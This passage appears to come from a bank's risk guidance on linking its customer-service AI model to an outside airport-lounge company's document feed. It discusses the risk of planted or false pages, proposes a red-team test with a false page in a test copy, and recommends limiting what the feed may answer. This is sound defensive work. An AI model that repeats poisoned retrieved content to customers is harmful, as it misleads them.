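The third change connects the assistant to a new document feed from an outside company that provides airport lounges to cardholders. Approving the feed also lets in documents that nobody has written yet. The FCA found that most firms didn't track changes made by third parties. Before the bank connects the feed, an independent reviewer should find out who can edit the lounge company's pages, whether the company will announce changes, and how quickly the bank can cut the connection. An outside assessor could try to plant a false page in a test copy.

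The reviewer should also limit what the feed can be used for. Lounge pages can answer questions about opening hours, but the search should ignore them when a customer asks about the bank's own fees. With that limit in place, the bank can treat updates like the travel insurer's booklets, with software holding back only the risky changes. A false opening hour might still get through and send a customer across the terminal for nothing, but that is a reasonable trade-off for not reading every page by hand.
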